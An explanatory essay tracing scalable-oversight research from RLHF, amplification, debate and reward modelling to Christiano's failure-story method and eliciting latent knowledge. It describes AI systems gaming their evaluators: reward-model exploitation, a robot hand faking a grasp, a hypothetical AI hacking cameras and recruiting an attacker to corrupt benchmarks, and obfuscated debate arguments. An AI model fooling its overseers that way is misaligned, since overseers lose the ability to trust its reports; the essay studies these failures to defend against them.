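# Theory-first and empirics-first research on overseeing advanced AI, and how the two diverged

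## The supervision problem and the first proposals, 2016 to 2018

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge well unaided. A programmer can check a ten-line script by reading it, but not a million-line codebase, and nobody can tell from the plans for a transit system how well it will serve its city in thirty years. Machine-learning systems learn from a training signal, which is a score or a set of examples that marks good behaviour. If the people supplying that signal cannot tell good work from bad, the system learns to produce whatever they mistake for good work.

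Researchers have worked on this problem in two ways. Some look for a method that they cannot find a way to make fail, even in theory, and even for a system far more capable than its overseers. The main group doing this work is the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Others test methods on current models and improve the ones that work, mostly at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the companies that build the models. Both approaches grew out of a few proposals that a small group at OpenAI and some colleagues at DeepMind made between 2016 and 2018.

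The goal of all of them was alignment in a fairly narrow sense. Christiano told the podcast host Daniel Filan that it meant that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition leaves open whether the AI succeeds and whose wishes count when people disagree.

### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Games keep score, which provides the reward. Most useful tasks have no score, and a hand-written reward often goes wrong in ways its author did not foresee. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead learned the reward from people's choices. The technique is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

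Three processes run side by side. The agent acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm pushes it towards higher predicted reward. A person watches pairs of video clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to assign scores that fit those choices, and its scores become the reward that the agent collects. If R(A) and R(B) are the reward model's total scores for two clips, the model's prediction is

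P(person prefers A to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal totals give 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Chess ratings turn a rating gap into a chance of winning in much the same way. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Because people sometimes make mistakes even on obvious comparisons, Christiano and colleagues assumed that one answer in ten was random.

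The method needed little human labour. With 700 human comparisons per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks, although they never saw the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Human feedback beat the ordinary algorithm on the driving game Enduro but failed to get the agent past the first level of Qbert. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which there was no ready-made score, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the team also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. DeepMind (2017), announcing the same work, said that some tasks needed as little as thirty minutes of feedback from non-experts. For an Atari game,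 Christiano and colleagues estimated that labour cost about $36 at the US minimum wage and computing cost $25, so reducing the amount of feedback further would bring little benefit.

Two failures in these experiments matter more here than the successes. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start and then froze the reward model, the agent learned to exploit the model's errors. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same volley indefinitely. Collecting new comparisons throughout training largely fixed this, because a person could see the odd behaviour and mark it down. In the other failure, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object placed itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Here the error came from the person giving feedback, and more feedback of the same kind would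 have reinforced the behaviour. OpenAI fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

Someone had to notice that the robot hand only appeared to grasp the object before anyone could add lines to help evaluators judge depth. Such errors are easy to spot with a robot hand, but much harder when the output is a proof in unfamiliar mathematics or a security policy for a large network. OpenAI conceded that the algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct". RLHF therefore extends human supervision beyond tasks that people can demonstrate, but only as far as tasks that they can recognise when done well.

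### Two standards for a solution

Researchers judge proposed solutions by two standards. Under the worst-case standard, they reject a proposal if anyone can give a failure story, meaning a concrete, plausible account of how it could fail badly. Researchers who use this standard worry mainly about egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Under empirical adequacy, researchers test a proposal on real models, judge it by how well it works, and improve it from there.

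In the robot hand example, a researcher working to empirical adequacy adds the white lines, measures how often the hand now really grasps the object, and looks for the next trick. A researcher working to the worst-case standard asks whether a more capable agent could learn to fool an evaluator who relies on the lines. If that is plausible, the lines are not a solution, even if no existing robot does this. The worst-case researcher can work without access to the dangerous system, but throws out methods that might have been good enough. The empirical researcher quickly learns what works today, but then needs a separate argument that it will work on stronger systems.

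Both camps also want a method to be competitive, meaning that it costs little more and performs little worse than the unaligned alternative. If a safe system is slow and expensive, everyone has a reason to build an unsafe one instead. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wanted "safe approaches to be competitive with unsafe alternatives". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) called the same property "economical" in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*.

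The two standards had not yet separated. Christiano did not write down the worst-case standard until 2021, in a methodology post. Leike and colleagues came close to stating the other when they wrote that they wanted a "minimal viable product" for alignment. They observed that physicists know enough to fly to the moon even though they cannot unify gravity with the other forces. They thought that fully trusting a system was impossible and unnecessary, and that it would be enough to say with confidence that new systems were more aligned than current ones. But they also required a method that would keep working for agents with superhuman performance across many domains, which a product that is viable today need not do.

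### Iterated amplification

If a person cannot judge a task alone, one remedy is to give them assistants, most obviously copies of the system being trained. Christiano developed this idea in blog posts from 2016 onward. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned it into a training procedure in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*.

A human, H, receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and writes a subquestion, which a copy of the model, X, answers. H reads the answer and writes another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H combines the results into an answer to the original question. The human and the copies together form the amplified system, which should be somewhat better than X alone. In the second stage, which researchers call distillation, X trains on pairs of original questions and final answers, learning to answer in a single step.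 The improved X makes a better assistant, so the amplified system improves too, and the loop repeats. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote a human answering questions with access to a model M, and summarizes the scheme as continually training M to imitate Amp(M).

At first X answers at random, so it can't help H. H can answer the easiest questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. With X's help, H can then answer questions that break down into easy ones. X learns to answer those too, and the range of questions they can answer grows. To save human time, another model learns to predict which subquestions H would ask and how H would combine the answers, and it generates most of the training data.

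One of the tasks in the paper can be worked by hand. A permutation is a rule that sends each item in a list to an item in the same list, with no two landing in the same place. Let the rule σ send 1 to 4, 4 to 2, 2 to 6, 6 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 back to 1. The task is to find where 1 ends up after five applications. H can look up single applications and knows that five steps can be split into two, two and one. H asks a copy of X where two steps from 1 lead, and it returns 2. H then asks where two steps from 2 lead, and gets 3. Finally, H looks up one step from 3 and reports 5, which is correct. This works only if X can already handle two steps, which it learned in the previous round, when H answered two-step and three-step questions by lookup alone. Once X can give five-step answers immediately, H can use it for ten or eleven steps. Five rounds cover every power below 64.

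Real tasks divide less neatly. Christiano and colleagues sketched how a person might compare two transit designs by asking about usefulness, cost and risks, then splitting usefulness into questions about things such as particular routes, groups of riders and likely delays. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) used the example of defending a computer network, which a person could divide into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and interactions between the two. Combining the answers takes value judgements about which risks to accept or how to weigh one benefit against another. No outside score defines a good answer. The goal enters only through how the human combines the answers, and X is supposed to learn it along with the skill. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improves through a similar loop, but the rules of the game determine who won.

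The method depends on the assumption that a human coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues argued that this assumption is easier to satisfy than it seems. The collaboration can be very inefficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10% better than one. The copies can also work in sequence, and they have no office politics. Human organisations lack these advantages and still outperform individuals in many fields.

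The experiments covered five algorithmic tasks: powers of a permutation, chains of variable assignments, sums over wildcard patterns, shortest paths in a graph, and finding the labelled root of a tree. The largest instances had 64 elements. For comparison, the researchers trained the same kind of network by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers. Amplification reached similar accuracy with a modest slowdown and about twice the computation per question, but it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, whereas supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers.

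That result matters because X was imitating a target made partly of X, with no correct answers to anchor it. Such training could easily have drifted or collapsed, but it did neither. The amplified system lost a little accuracy with each extra level of depth, because it needed several correct subanswers at once. However, a hard-coded algorithm stood in for the human in all five tasks, and the paper states that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

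The two standards also conflict in another way, though the paper did not put it in those terms. After distillation, X need not reason the way H did. It may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which Christiano and colleagues counted as an advantage because solving a problem piece by piece is often far less efficient. Competitiveness more or less requires that X be free to use such shortcuts, but this means that careful human reasoning at every step does not by itself guarantee anything about how X arrives at its answers.

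### Debate

Irving and colleagues thought of debate while trying to understand amplification better. Irving also drew on AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, according to Perry in the podcast interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*. In a debate, two AI agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which agent said the most useful true thing. One agent's win is the other's loss, and both train by playing against copies of themselves. After training, the agent's opening answer can be used without holding the debate.

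In the paper's running example, two agents debate where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of the passport, because an opponent with every reason to find the flaw will raise it. The agents follow one line of argument down to something the judge can settle, rather than listing every consideration for and against each place. An agent that switches to a new argument midway concedes the old one.

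The proposal in "AI safety via debate" depends on the claim that "in the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this is true, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

To study how far such a game could extend what a limited judge can decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, which roughly means its running time stays manageable as questions get longer, and gave the debaters unlimited computing power. Alone, the judge can handle the class of problems known as P. If a single agent proposes a solution and the judge checks it, the pair can handle NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to check even when they are hard to find, as in Sudoku. If Bob can then reply, Alice is right when there is some statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge still sides with her,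 or in symbols ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where q is the question and H the judge. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula and extends the range of problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The proof of the debate result is short because, by a textbook theorem, every PSPACE problem can be written as such an alternating formula.

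Counting primes illustrates the mechanism. There are six primes below 16, but Alice claims there are seven. The judge asks her to split her count into numbers below 8 and numbers from 8 to 15. The true counts are four and two, so she must lie about at least one half. If she claims four and three, Bob challenges the upper half. She then claims one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15, and Bob challenges the second group. She splits that into one prime in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob challenges the last pair, and she has to say that 15 is prime. The judge checks that one number and Alice loses. Four splits were enough for sixteen numbers, and each further split doubles the range. A judge who can add and test one number for primality can therefore referee a dispute over a count that no computer could carry out by brute force.

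The argument makes strong assumptions about the judge, who never errs on the final step, and the debaters, who both play perfectly. In particular, Bob must always know which half contains the lie. If he can tell that the total is wrong but cannot locate the error, Alice can get away with the lie. A version of this problem, known as obfuscated arguments, later did much to weaken the original hopes for debate. The argument also gives the honest side unlimited computing power. Later theorems relax this assumption, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), where the side arguing for the truth can win within a limited computing time. Irving and colleagues themselves called the complexity results "analogies only". The results do show that the structure of the game does not by itself limit the debaters to what the judge could have checked alone.

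They tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Debate is meant for agents that think better than the judge. No such agents existed, so the researchers used agents that knew more than the judge did. The debaters saw the whole image. They took turns revealing pixels, four or six in total and all from the inked part of the digit, and the judge, an image classifier, saw only those pixels. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the debater arguing for the false digit could choose misleading ones.

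| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar free to change its story | Honest side wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The last column shows the version that matches the proposal. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits in separate games and won if any of them succeeded, so the honest side had to beat every possible lie. A liar that did not have to commit to one false digit did much better, which fits the theory, since stating a claim in advance reduces the arguments that the other side must cover. Moving second also helped the honest side. With six pixels, it won 90.4% of games when the liar went first and 87.4% when it went first itself. Successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9, perhaps because the rules allowed only inked pixels, so an honest player could not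 reveal a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink.

The debaters in this test were untrained search procedures that looked ahead through 10,000 simulated continuations per move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore approximates perfect play and shows that honesty has the advantage in this game. It does not test whether training would lead an agent to discover that advantage, and pixels are a poor substitute for sentences because they cannot be false. The team also built a website where people could debate whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, with one truthful pixel per side. In informal games the honest player usually won.

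The paper has a long section on reasons to worry, starting with the human judge. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe. The complexity argument implies that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability and may not work below it, and nobody knew which side people were on. Averaging over several judges or training them might help. Some questions also depend on many weak pieces of evidence, so following a single line of argument could mislead. Noise is a related problem, because Alice can describe a long random process in which every step is plausible but the outcome is very improbable, and Bob cannot point to any single false step.

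Training the agents might also run in circles. Both could become honest, lose the habit of catching lies for want of practice, and then one could start lying again and win for a while. No one knew whether nearly perfect play would also be nearly honest. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the paper, said that agents trained to debate use more computation than agents trained to answer directly, so less safe methods that need less computation could win out. Irving and colleagues replied that arguing against oneself is a good way to think, so the effort may not be wasted, and that people may not want answers that no one can explain. These are reasonable hopes, but in 2018 no measurements supported them.

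Debate and amplification are closely related. PSPACE can be described equivalently in terms of long games between opponents, as in debate, or deep recursion, in which a procedure calls itself on smaller pieces, as in amplification. The practical difference is that in amplification a human, or a model imitating one, has to think of the important subquestion, while in debate an opponent searches for it. Having an opponent search helps when there are thousands of possible subquestions and only one exposes the error.

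### Recursive reward modelling

DeepMind's proposal started from RLHF and kept its central feature, which is that people judge results without having to produce them. In Leike and colleagues' version, an agent, A₁, learns a task that people can evaluate unaided. A₁ then helps a person evaluate A₂'s work on a harder task, and A₂ helps with A₃. The help can be summaries, background information, or an analysis of what is going on inside the new agent.

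If the task is to write a fantasy novel, reading the whole book for every round of feedback would take a person far too long. Instead, assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and comment on the flow of the prose, and the person could score the book from their reports. These jobs are easier than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them, so people can train the assistants in the ordinary way. For an agent that runs experiments and writes research papers, the assistant would act as a peer reviewer.

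The scheme depends on evaluation being easier than production. Leike and colleagues supported this with the common belief that P and NP differ, but noted that checking the answer to a yes-or-no question can be as hard as finding it. They therefore proposed asking for an explanation along with the answer, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to devise.

They described the method as an instance of iterated amplification, with reward modelling in place of imitation. An imitator learns to match what the human and the assistants would have written, whereas an agent that learns from their judgements can find solutions that none of them would have thought of, as long as they can recognise a good one. Such an agent can also find solutions that only look good. In an Atari experiment that the paper reproduces, an agent trained against a frozen reward model earned ever higher predicted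 rewards while its game score collapsed. Leike and colleagues called this kind of exploitation possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling.

Recursion adds two risks. The assistants have to cover every aspect that matters, because the new agent may do anything with an aspect nobody evaluates. If no assistant checks the novel for plagiarism, nothing discourages the agent from copying. Small mistakes by A₁ could also turn into larger mistakes in A₂. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors grow or shrink along the chain. They asked for a minimal viable product in the paper, but they also made the kind of argument a worst-case researcher would make. If someone could bound the errors, they wrote, the whole sequence would be aligned by an argument like mathematical induction, because the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent yields another.

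### One programme, with theory and experiment together

The same few people wrote most of this work. Christiano and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, co-wrote the papers on human preferences, amplification and debate. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, was the second author of the preferences paper and the first author of the reward modelling paper. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. OpenAI said that amplification built on its work on human feedback and shared features with debate, and that it was scaling up all three approaches.

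The papers mixed theoretical and empirical work. *AI safety via debate* contains both a theorem with its proof and experimental results on handwritten digits. The amplification paper argues in general terms that people can break up hard tasks, then reports training runs on permutations. Leike and colleagues proposed both testing and theoretical guarantees as ways to establish trust in an agent. Irving and colleagues expected much of the remaining work on debate to be empirical, but thought more theory would also be valuable.

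The experiments had not yet tested the part of each proposal that involved people. A hand-coded algorithm had replaced the human who breaks up questions, and an image classifier had replaced the human who judges debates. Nobody had tried recursive reward modelling with a real chain of assistants. The obvious next test was in ordinary language, but the models of 2018 could not yet hold a conversation worth judging. In the meantime, researchers who wanted evidence about debate had to use human debaters or look for flaws in the proposal by reasoning about it.

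## How failure stories changed the theoretical programme, 2018 to 2021

Christiano co-wrote the 2018 papers on debate and amplification, but by early that year he already thought amplification was missing something fundamental. He said so in the comments under *My research methodology* (2021), the blog post in which he set out the worst-case standard, after Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked what had changed his mind. People had pointed out as early as 2016 that amplification would struggle with translation if the human helper knew only one of the two languages, because splitting a text into smaller pieces does not help someone who can't read any of them. Shah thought the later objections mostly restated this one more clearly.

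Christiano remembered discussing the translation example at a workshop in about 2016. He hoped then that the learning could happen inside amplification, with copies of the model studying the foreign texts and passing their conclusions up the tree of subquestions. Until mid-2017 he thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes. He had moved to applied work in the same year as the workshop, to help get it going, and his theoretical views changed more slowly after that. By Filan's account, he eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team.

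When Christiano changed his mind, he talked it over at OpenAI mostly with Irving, his co-author on the debate paper, who was less worried. Christiano put this partly down to a difference in method, since he was asking about the worst case while Irving wanted "something that's good enough to work in practice".

Christiano went back to theory in 2021. He told Shah that this was definitely not because applied work had shown that the algorithms were not ready. He had already had doubts for three years, and had spent most of that time on applied work anyway. He added that he knew plenty of people who thought it was unreasonable both to have left theory in 2016 and to return to it when he did.

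### Proposing an algorithm, then breaking it

Most techniques for stopping an AI from deceiving its developers depend on facts about neural networks, such as what they learn, how they generalise and how both change as the networks grow. Christiano wanted a technique that would work however those facts turned out. In *My research methodology* he described his research as switching between thinking of an alignment algorithm that might work and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails. He rejected an algorithm if it could lead to egregious misalignment or would be uncompetitive.

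He thought such a demanding standard could make the work easier in some ways. Thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often quicker than finding out how it behaves in practice. Toy cases are fair tests because the algorithm has to work there too. An algorithm that survives a wide range of failure stories has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like.

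If he could not break an algorithm, he tried to break the whole family it belonged to. If that failed too, he filled in more of the algorithm's details, since a precise proposal is easier to attack. If every algorithm seemed bound to fail, he used the failure stories to guide the design of a new one. When he had no new ideas, he looked for contradictions in the stories. This sometimes led him to add an assumption about the world and discard the stories that violated it.

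The search could end in two ways. He might find a precise algorithm for which he still had no failure story, and it would then be time to build and test it. Or he might combine the stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible, which he also counted as a kind of victory.

One commenter compared this to counterexample-guided search, a technique for writing and checking software. A computer proposes a program that works on a short list of inputs, then looks for an input that makes the program fail. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list and proposes a new program. The loop ends when no failing input exists, which a computer can sometimes prove. Christiano's loop ends when people cannot think of another failure, which is much weaker evidence that none exists.

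Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no visible failure story at 25–50%. This differs from the chance of solving alignment, because such a strategy could still fail for a reason nobody had imagined. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* records a similar earlier estimate, of at least one in three for solving AI safety on paper in advance. In 2021 he also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, which was one reason he wanted applied work to go on in parallel.

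Christiano admitted that the optimistic end of his estimate came largely from intuition. He argued that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also felt that an AI plotting against its developers was the sort of failure good design should rule out, much as opening a zip file should never let a stranger record your keystrokes. One commenter objected to his calling this failure "extreme and somewhat strange", arguing that it would happen by default and that nobody could yet write code to avoid it. Christiano removed the phrase and agreed that the failure was in some sense the default without extensive countermeasures, but he still thought it looked preventable.

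### Human feedback and hacked cameras

Christiano's first case was an AI that learns from human feedback. It watches the world through cameras and acts through motors. One model learns to predict what the cameras will show after a given series of actions. A reward model learns from people's ratings of the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a high score.

In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about the world than the raters understand. Some plans have the AI gain influence in ways the raters cannot see and then use it to feed the cameras false footage. This footage can look better than any future the AI could really bring about, so the search picks one of those plans. Christiano added details to see whether the story held together. For example, the AI's task might be to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files, which opens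 a security hole that no human understands, and sends a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. The attacker then corrupts the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

A simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object had exploited its evaluators in the same way, but in that case a person noticed. Christiano thought that this kind of hacking was pretty likely eventually, though far from certain. A failure story consistent with what he knew about the world was enough for him to move on to other algorithms.

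### Obfuscated arguments

The obvious improvement is to give raters AI assistants that point out what they missed. Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all do this in some form. Debate works only if the honest side can find the flaw in a bad argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on tests of this at OpenAI with human debaters and judges.

The debaters argued about physics problems. To qualify, judges had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong, so that they could follow an argument but not solve the problem themselves. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team kept changing the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous claim and later choose whichever meaning suited them. The team responded by adding cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of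 the debater saved at the moment of the claim. People can't be copied, so one workaround was to question a teammate who had read the debate only up to that point. In theory, cross-examination also extended the class of problems debate could solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long.

The team had no fix for what Barnes and Christiano called an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither debater can locate. A dishonest debater can often build one. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater says that it has prime factors and can show this, because quick tests reveal that a number is composite without finding its factors. The dishonest debater says that it has none, claiming that there is no factor below some number X and no factor above X.

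At least one of those claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. Anyone who could reliably tell could find a factor by repeatedly narrowing the range. When Alice lied about the number of primes below 16, Bob won because he always knew which half of her count was wrong. Here he would have to guess, and as the ranges get narrower, almost every claim he could challenge is true.

The trick also works without large numbers. A debater who wants to defend a false claim, F, can pick a statement, A, that both sides think is as likely to be true as false. She asserts that A is true and that A implies F. If A is false, the first assertion is wrong, and if A is true, the second is wrong. She can defend each assertion in the same way with another fifty-fifty statement, which gives four assertions, exactly one of them wrong. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, each with about a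 0.1% chance of being the wrong one, so the honest debater can insist that there is an error but can't say where.

Judges cannot simply reject arguments like this, because honest arguments can look the same. A correct explanation may also need hundreds of steps, and a dishonest opponent can insist that one of them must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano drew up honest arguments for their physics problems, in which the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step to side with the honest debater. They thought this was probably unreasonable. Experts often rely on intuition from solving many similar problems, and they may struggle to turn it into steps that a layperson can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) makes the related point that a computation may be short in a form an AI can judge but far too long to write out in a form a human can judge.

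The original theorem had avoided these problems by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with limited debaters, people can essentially trust only what the debaters could verify with their own resources. In complexity terms, this reduces debate's reach to a class called MA, in which one party writes out a complete proof of manageable length and a judge checks it using random numbers. A reader suggested letting both debaters write out their full arguments at the start, but the reply was that this works only for arguments short enough to write down. Amplification has the same difficulty, because a question may be split into subquestions that the model cannot answer, and nobody can tell such a split from a good one without expanding the whole tree of subquestions.

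Irving and others had raised the general problem years earlier, as a case where perfect play takes too much computation. The experiments suggested that the problem was not rare, since people could build obfuscated arguments in ordinary language for every physics question the team was studying. A serious theoretical obstacle to debate had therefore come from experiments that involved no AI. The evidence was informal, however. Barnes and Christiano published example arguments instead of win rates, and nobody had systematically checked whether other experts could spot the flaws.

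### Inaccessible information

Barnes and Christiano distinguished between knowledge from step-by-step reasoning and knowledge from finding patterns in data. Obfuscated arguments are a problem even for the first kind, which debate was supposed to handle well. Christiano had already told a different failure story about the second kind.

*Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) starts with a model that predicts what Alice will say next. Anyone can check its predictions by listening to her. The model may predict well because it represents what she is thinking, but nobody can check a statement about her thoughts, so nobody can train the model directly to report them. Christiano calls information accessible if people can check it, or if a model that learns from checkable facts would also report it correctly, and inaccessible otherwise. For example, the balance on a bank statement is accessible,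 but how much money the account holder really has may not be.

In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagined a world with machine learning but without Newton's mechanics. A network could learn to predict the planets' positions many days ahead, but its forecasts alone would not explain gravity. Asking a model for explanations and rewarding the good ones is not enough either. Where trainers cannot check the explanations, a model that learns to say whatever they would find most convincing earns the same reward as one that learns to report what it believes. ARC took up this problem later in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge.

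Amplification and debate do not solve the problem, because of how the AI acquires its knowledge. In the version of the story in *My research methodology*, an AI watches a lot of video while its training procedure tries many possible models of the physical world and keeps a good one. The intermediate results of that search are too large to store in the finished network and take too much computation to reproduce when someone asks a question. An assistant therefore can't take a person through the reasons for believing the chosen model, and the only evidence for it is its record of good predictions.

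Suppose this model can predict what code is running on a computer that no camera shows. Such predictions would be valuable, so people who refused to use them would lose out to competitors, but anyone who relied on them could end up approving a plan in which that computer later hacks their cameras. Shah's translation example is similar. A model can learn a language from a mass of text, and the only argument for its translations may be that its predictions have been good.

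### Imitative generalization

Christiano's next proposal was to search only for models that people can understand, so that there would be nothing to extract afterwards. Barnes explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021), using photographs of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photographs is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photographs are on grass. An ordinary network might learn that white pixels in the bottom half of a picture mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled photographs as well as "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf", but a person knows that the second rule makes more sense.

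Let z be a set of written instructions for labelling dogs. One model learns to predict how plausible a person would find z before seeing any labels. Another learns to predict how likely a person who believed z would think it that photograph x should have label y. Training then looks for the z that gives the highest value of

log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z),

where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs. Both husky rules score equally on the sum, so the first term decides, and it favours the fluffy dog. People then use the winning instructions to label some of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them. The method amounts to Bayesian updating with a human's prior beliefs. People decide how to generalise from snow to grass, and the network only has to imitate them on photographs like those it trained on.

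The hard part is choosing what z should be. Instructions that contained everything a vision network knows would be extremely long, and some knowledge, perhaps about how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. z could also be a neural network with notes on what each part does, but the notes have to be true. A part that detects snow could have the note "husky detector" and still fit all the labelled photographs. Barnes called the scheme "more of a research proposal than an algorithm".

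Christiano's failure story for it was more exotic than the others. An AI learns a model of the world made entirely of atoms and predicts human behaviour by simulating those atoms. It also learns how to read its training data off the simulation, for instance by looking up the bits in a simulated computer, but it learns nothing explicit about how atoms relate to the things people care about. Explaining that relation would make z more complicated, and so less probable, without improving its predictions, so z scores higher without the explanation. A person could then use z to predict the next pixel of a video and still not know whether someone had hacked the camera.

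When Christiano looked more closely at the story, he found that it contradicted itself, because a computer cannot run a detailed atomic simulation of a world that includes the computer. But the problem remained in a more realistic version, where the AI has to take shortcuts but its concepts could still be lower-level than ours, or just alien. He decided that this could probably happen and went back to improving or replacing the algorithm.

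A commenter asked why people would not notice that they could learn nothing from the model about what they cared about, and have the AI search for another. They might well notice, but a new search with the same scoring rule would tend to find the same kind of model, and rejecting all such models would mean giving up the models' predictions.

### Objections to the method

The verdict on every algorithm depends on which failure stories count as plausible, and Shah could not see how Christiano decided this. One general story seems to fit any algorithm. Its designers overlook some circumstance, the AI learns a rule of thumb that works everywhere else, and the rule fails when that circumstance arises. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano said that he basically started from this story. He then asked what the rule and the circumstance were and why the failure would kill people,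 adding detail until he found a contradiction or felt convinced that the rest could be made to fit. Until then, he treated the story as plausible.

Christiano agreed that judging whether a failure story is concrete enough takes discretion, since nobody can specify a billion parameters one by one. Shah liked the approach but doubted he could use it himself, because he did not share Christiano's sense of when a story was concrete enough. This is a weakness, because two careful researchers could examine the same algorithm and disagree about whether it had failed, with no measurement to settle the matter. Christiano did not think he needed a sharp line, because he expected the most plausible remaining story to become less plausible as algorithms improved, until it was obviously far-fetched.

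Another commenter worried that solutions to toy problems tend to fail on real ones. Christiano mainly used toy cases to reject algorithms. He knew of no alignment scheme that relied on a model being complicated, so he doubted that a scheme that failed on simple reasoning would work on messier reasoning. He accepted that a scheme could pass the simple cases and fail the complex ones, and planned to move on to complex cases later. In 2021 no algorithm had passed even the simple cases, so the objection would matter more once an algorithm did.

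Christiano had also compared his work to early cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, asked why this comparison did not make Christiano far more pessimistic, as it had Dai. Even a system with a security proof can be open to attacks that the proof does not cover. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe such attacks in advance, and that the holes remain because people do not care enough about security to fix them. He guessed, for example, that experts already knew of a material weakness in the security proof for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. He also doubted that the two fields were so alike, since alignment is more about not creating an adversary.

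Their disagreement depends partly on whether theorists had described the attacks on real systems before anyone carried them out, a historical question that neither settled in the exchange. If they usually had, a long search that finds no failure story is decent evidence of safety. If they often missed attacks even with exact definitions to work from, a search based on informal stories is weaker evidence. Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where people's analyses had gone wrong in subtle ways. Either way, before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he wanted to supplement the search with proofs of whichever properties could be proved, tests on inputs chosen to cause failures, and training runs made deliberately as bad as the safety argument was supposed to tolerate.

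## Eliciting latent knowledge, 2021 to 2022

ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), in December 2021. It turned Christiano's stories about hacked cameras into the single problem of how to train an AI to tell people when it predicts that a plan will tamper with its cameras. This problem is called eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and Xu at ARC.

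### A vault, a predictor and a reporter

ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and too many sensors and moving parts for its owner to operate well, so an AI runs it. Like the AI in Christiano's first failure story, this AI chooses its actions by searching for those whose predicted footage people would rate highly. ARC called the model that predicts the footage the "predictor".

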